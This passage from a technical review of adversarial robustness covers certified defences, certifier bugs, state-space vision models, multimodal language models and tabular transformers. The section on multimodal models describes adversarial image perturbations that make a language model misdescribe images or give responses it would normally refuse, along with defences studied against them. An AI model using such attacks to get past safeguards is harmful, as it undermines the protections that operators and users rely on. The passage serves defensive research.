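Randomised smoothing, which Shao and colleagues used to certify both ViTs and ResNets, avoids the problem. Brau and colleagues explain that the noise itself imposes a Lipschitz limit. If $\hat f(x)$ is the probability of a class under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat f(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any underlying network. Smoothing requires many runs of the network per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the two leading approaches to certified L2 robustness.

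### Errors in the certifier

A theorem about a network can give false guarantees if the program that applies it has errors. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, a well-known method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration described by Brau and colleagues, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust within an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples were common within that distance.

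One source of error is the power method, the usual way to estimate a layer's largest singular value. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 5% too low in each of ten layers, their product is 40% too low, and the radius is 1.67 times what it should be. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids this error by approaching the value from above. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt trains with reduced numerical precision, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout the process.

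### State-space vision models

State-space models offer another way to relate distant patches without attention. They read the patches as a sequence and keep a running summary $h$, which they update at each patch $x_t$:

$$h_t=A\,h_{t-1}+B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t .$$

The output $y_t$ can therefore depend on every earlier patch. VMamba, a vision model of this kind, scans the image in several directions so that each patch receives information from all sides.

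*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) concludes that VMamba is more robust than transformers. On ImageNet, the base-size VMamba was more accurate than the base-size Swin by 4.1 points under FGSM and 12.2 points under PGD. The advantage didn't grow reliably with model size, and the paper describes VMamba's scalability under attack as relatively weak.

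PGD took only five steps of 0.5/255 here, and the paper reports no attack designed around the scanning mechanism. The comparison with Swin is also a problem, because the researchers chose Swin as the most robust of three transformers under the same two attacks. Shao and colleagues had already found that PGD overstated Swin's robustness, so a short PGD run may mismeasure the robustness of Swin, VMamba or both. The VMamba result justifies a stronger test but doesn't show that state-space models are more robust.

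Such a test would need small perturbation budgets. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) includes CNNs and ViTs for comparison, and perturbations of 4/255 reduced all of them to 0.2% accuracy or less. At 1/255, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B had accuracies of 30% to 31%, within 1.4 points of one another.

The differences were much larger when the paper restricted perturbations of 4/255 to part of the frequency range. With high frequencies only, ViT-B kept 46.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 28.7%. ResNet-50 did better with low frequencies only, keeping 91.4% compared with 87.4% for ViT-B. These figures agree with earlier findings that ViTs rely less on fine detail, but they also show that this helps little against an attacker who can use every frequency.

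### Vision encoders in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about images. A vision encoder, often the transformer from CLIP, turns the image into vectors, and a small projection layer passes these to the language model. An attacker can alter the pixels to make the model describe the image wrongly or produce a response it would normally refuse.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (June 2026) traced the weakness mainly to the vision encoder. Even when the attack uses gradients through the whole system, the harmful signal is already present in the visual features before they reach the language model. Adversarial training helped when the system started from a robust encoder, but it made a system with an ordinary CLIP encoder worse on both clean and attacked images.

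Malik and colleagues predicted which encoders would work by fitting a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's and testing the result with ten-step PGD at 1/255. Encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did poorly, including a ViT-B/16, a ResNet-101, a wide ResNet and a ConvNeXt-L. Two encoders that were first adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned images did well. Training on captions seems to matter more than the choice between convolution and attention, although the successful encoders were also in a larger size class.

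Building the successful encoders into a multimodal model raised its accuracy in answering visual questions under strong attacks by an average of 11.7%, compared with using earlier robust encoders that had to stay compatible with CLIP's features. Caption scores rose by 28 points on CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people. Adversarially training the whole system added another 4.3% to question accuracy and 1.9 points to caption scores.

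Malik and colleagues also found that strong random transformations of the image protected ordinary models almost as well as a robust encoder did. The attacker in this test had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. The protection may fail against an attacker who knows about them, since Athalye and colleagues completely broke a similar defence, random resizing.

### Transformers for tables

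Outside images, the most direct comparison of transformers with fully connected networks uses tabular data, such as census records or loan applications. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression, a fully connected network and two transformers on eleven data sets. They used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs throughout, and scaled numerical features to between 0 and 1. They tested the models against five attacks, including FGSM, ten-step PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

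Three of the data sets mixed numbers with categories such as marital status. On these, He and colleagues found that attacks generally needed larger budgets to succeed as often against both transformers as against the other models. The difference was clearest on Adult, a set of census records. On the eight purely numerical data sets, logistic regression was the easiest model to attack, but transformers had no consistent advantage over the fully connected network.

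Several results cast doubt on the transformers' lead even on the mixed data. On a breast cancer data set, attacks on FTTransformer, one of the two transformers, sometimes succeeded less often as the budget grew, which is a sign of a failing attack. He and colleagues suggest gradient masking as a possible cause. The Carlini–Wagner attack sometimes did barely better than random noise, probably because it took only ten optimisation steps for each value of its constant. FTTransformer was also the least accurate of the four models on unaltered Adult records, at 79.9% against 83.4% for the fully connected network, and a model that fits its data loosely can be harder to fool. TabTransformer, the other transformer, matched the fully connected network's accuracy, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

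He and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 1.27 for PGD against logistic regression on a data set with five numerical features. They give 0.3 as the standard L-infinity budget for this part of the study, which allows an L2 change of at most 0.67 across those features. Either the attack exceeded its budget or the distance came from a different setting.

Attacks designed for images are also poorly suited to tables. A record can change from "married" to "single", but not to 70% married and 30% single, and many columns constrain one another. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) introduced CAA, a stronger attack that respects these constraints. Like AutoAttack, it runs a gradient attack first, then a search attack on the records that are still correctly classified. *TabularBench* (2024) adopted CAA for a benchmark of tabular networks and their defences. Repeating the comparison on Adult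 with CAA would better test whether self-attention helps. The TabTransformer paper claimed only that the model's representation of categories makes it more robust to noise, which is a much weaker property than resistance to an attacker.

*Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (Basuki and Kurniasih, 2026) compared a TabTransformer with fully connected networks and decision trees on network traffic. The adversarial records were produced by a generator trained to create samples near the boundary between classes, rather than by making small changes to real records. When the training data included no generated records, the performance of all three types of model dropped by 100% on the adversarial records. Adding generated records to the training data removed the drop for every model, with or without attention. Because the same kind of generator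 produced the training and test records, the improvement may not extend to attacks that use another method.
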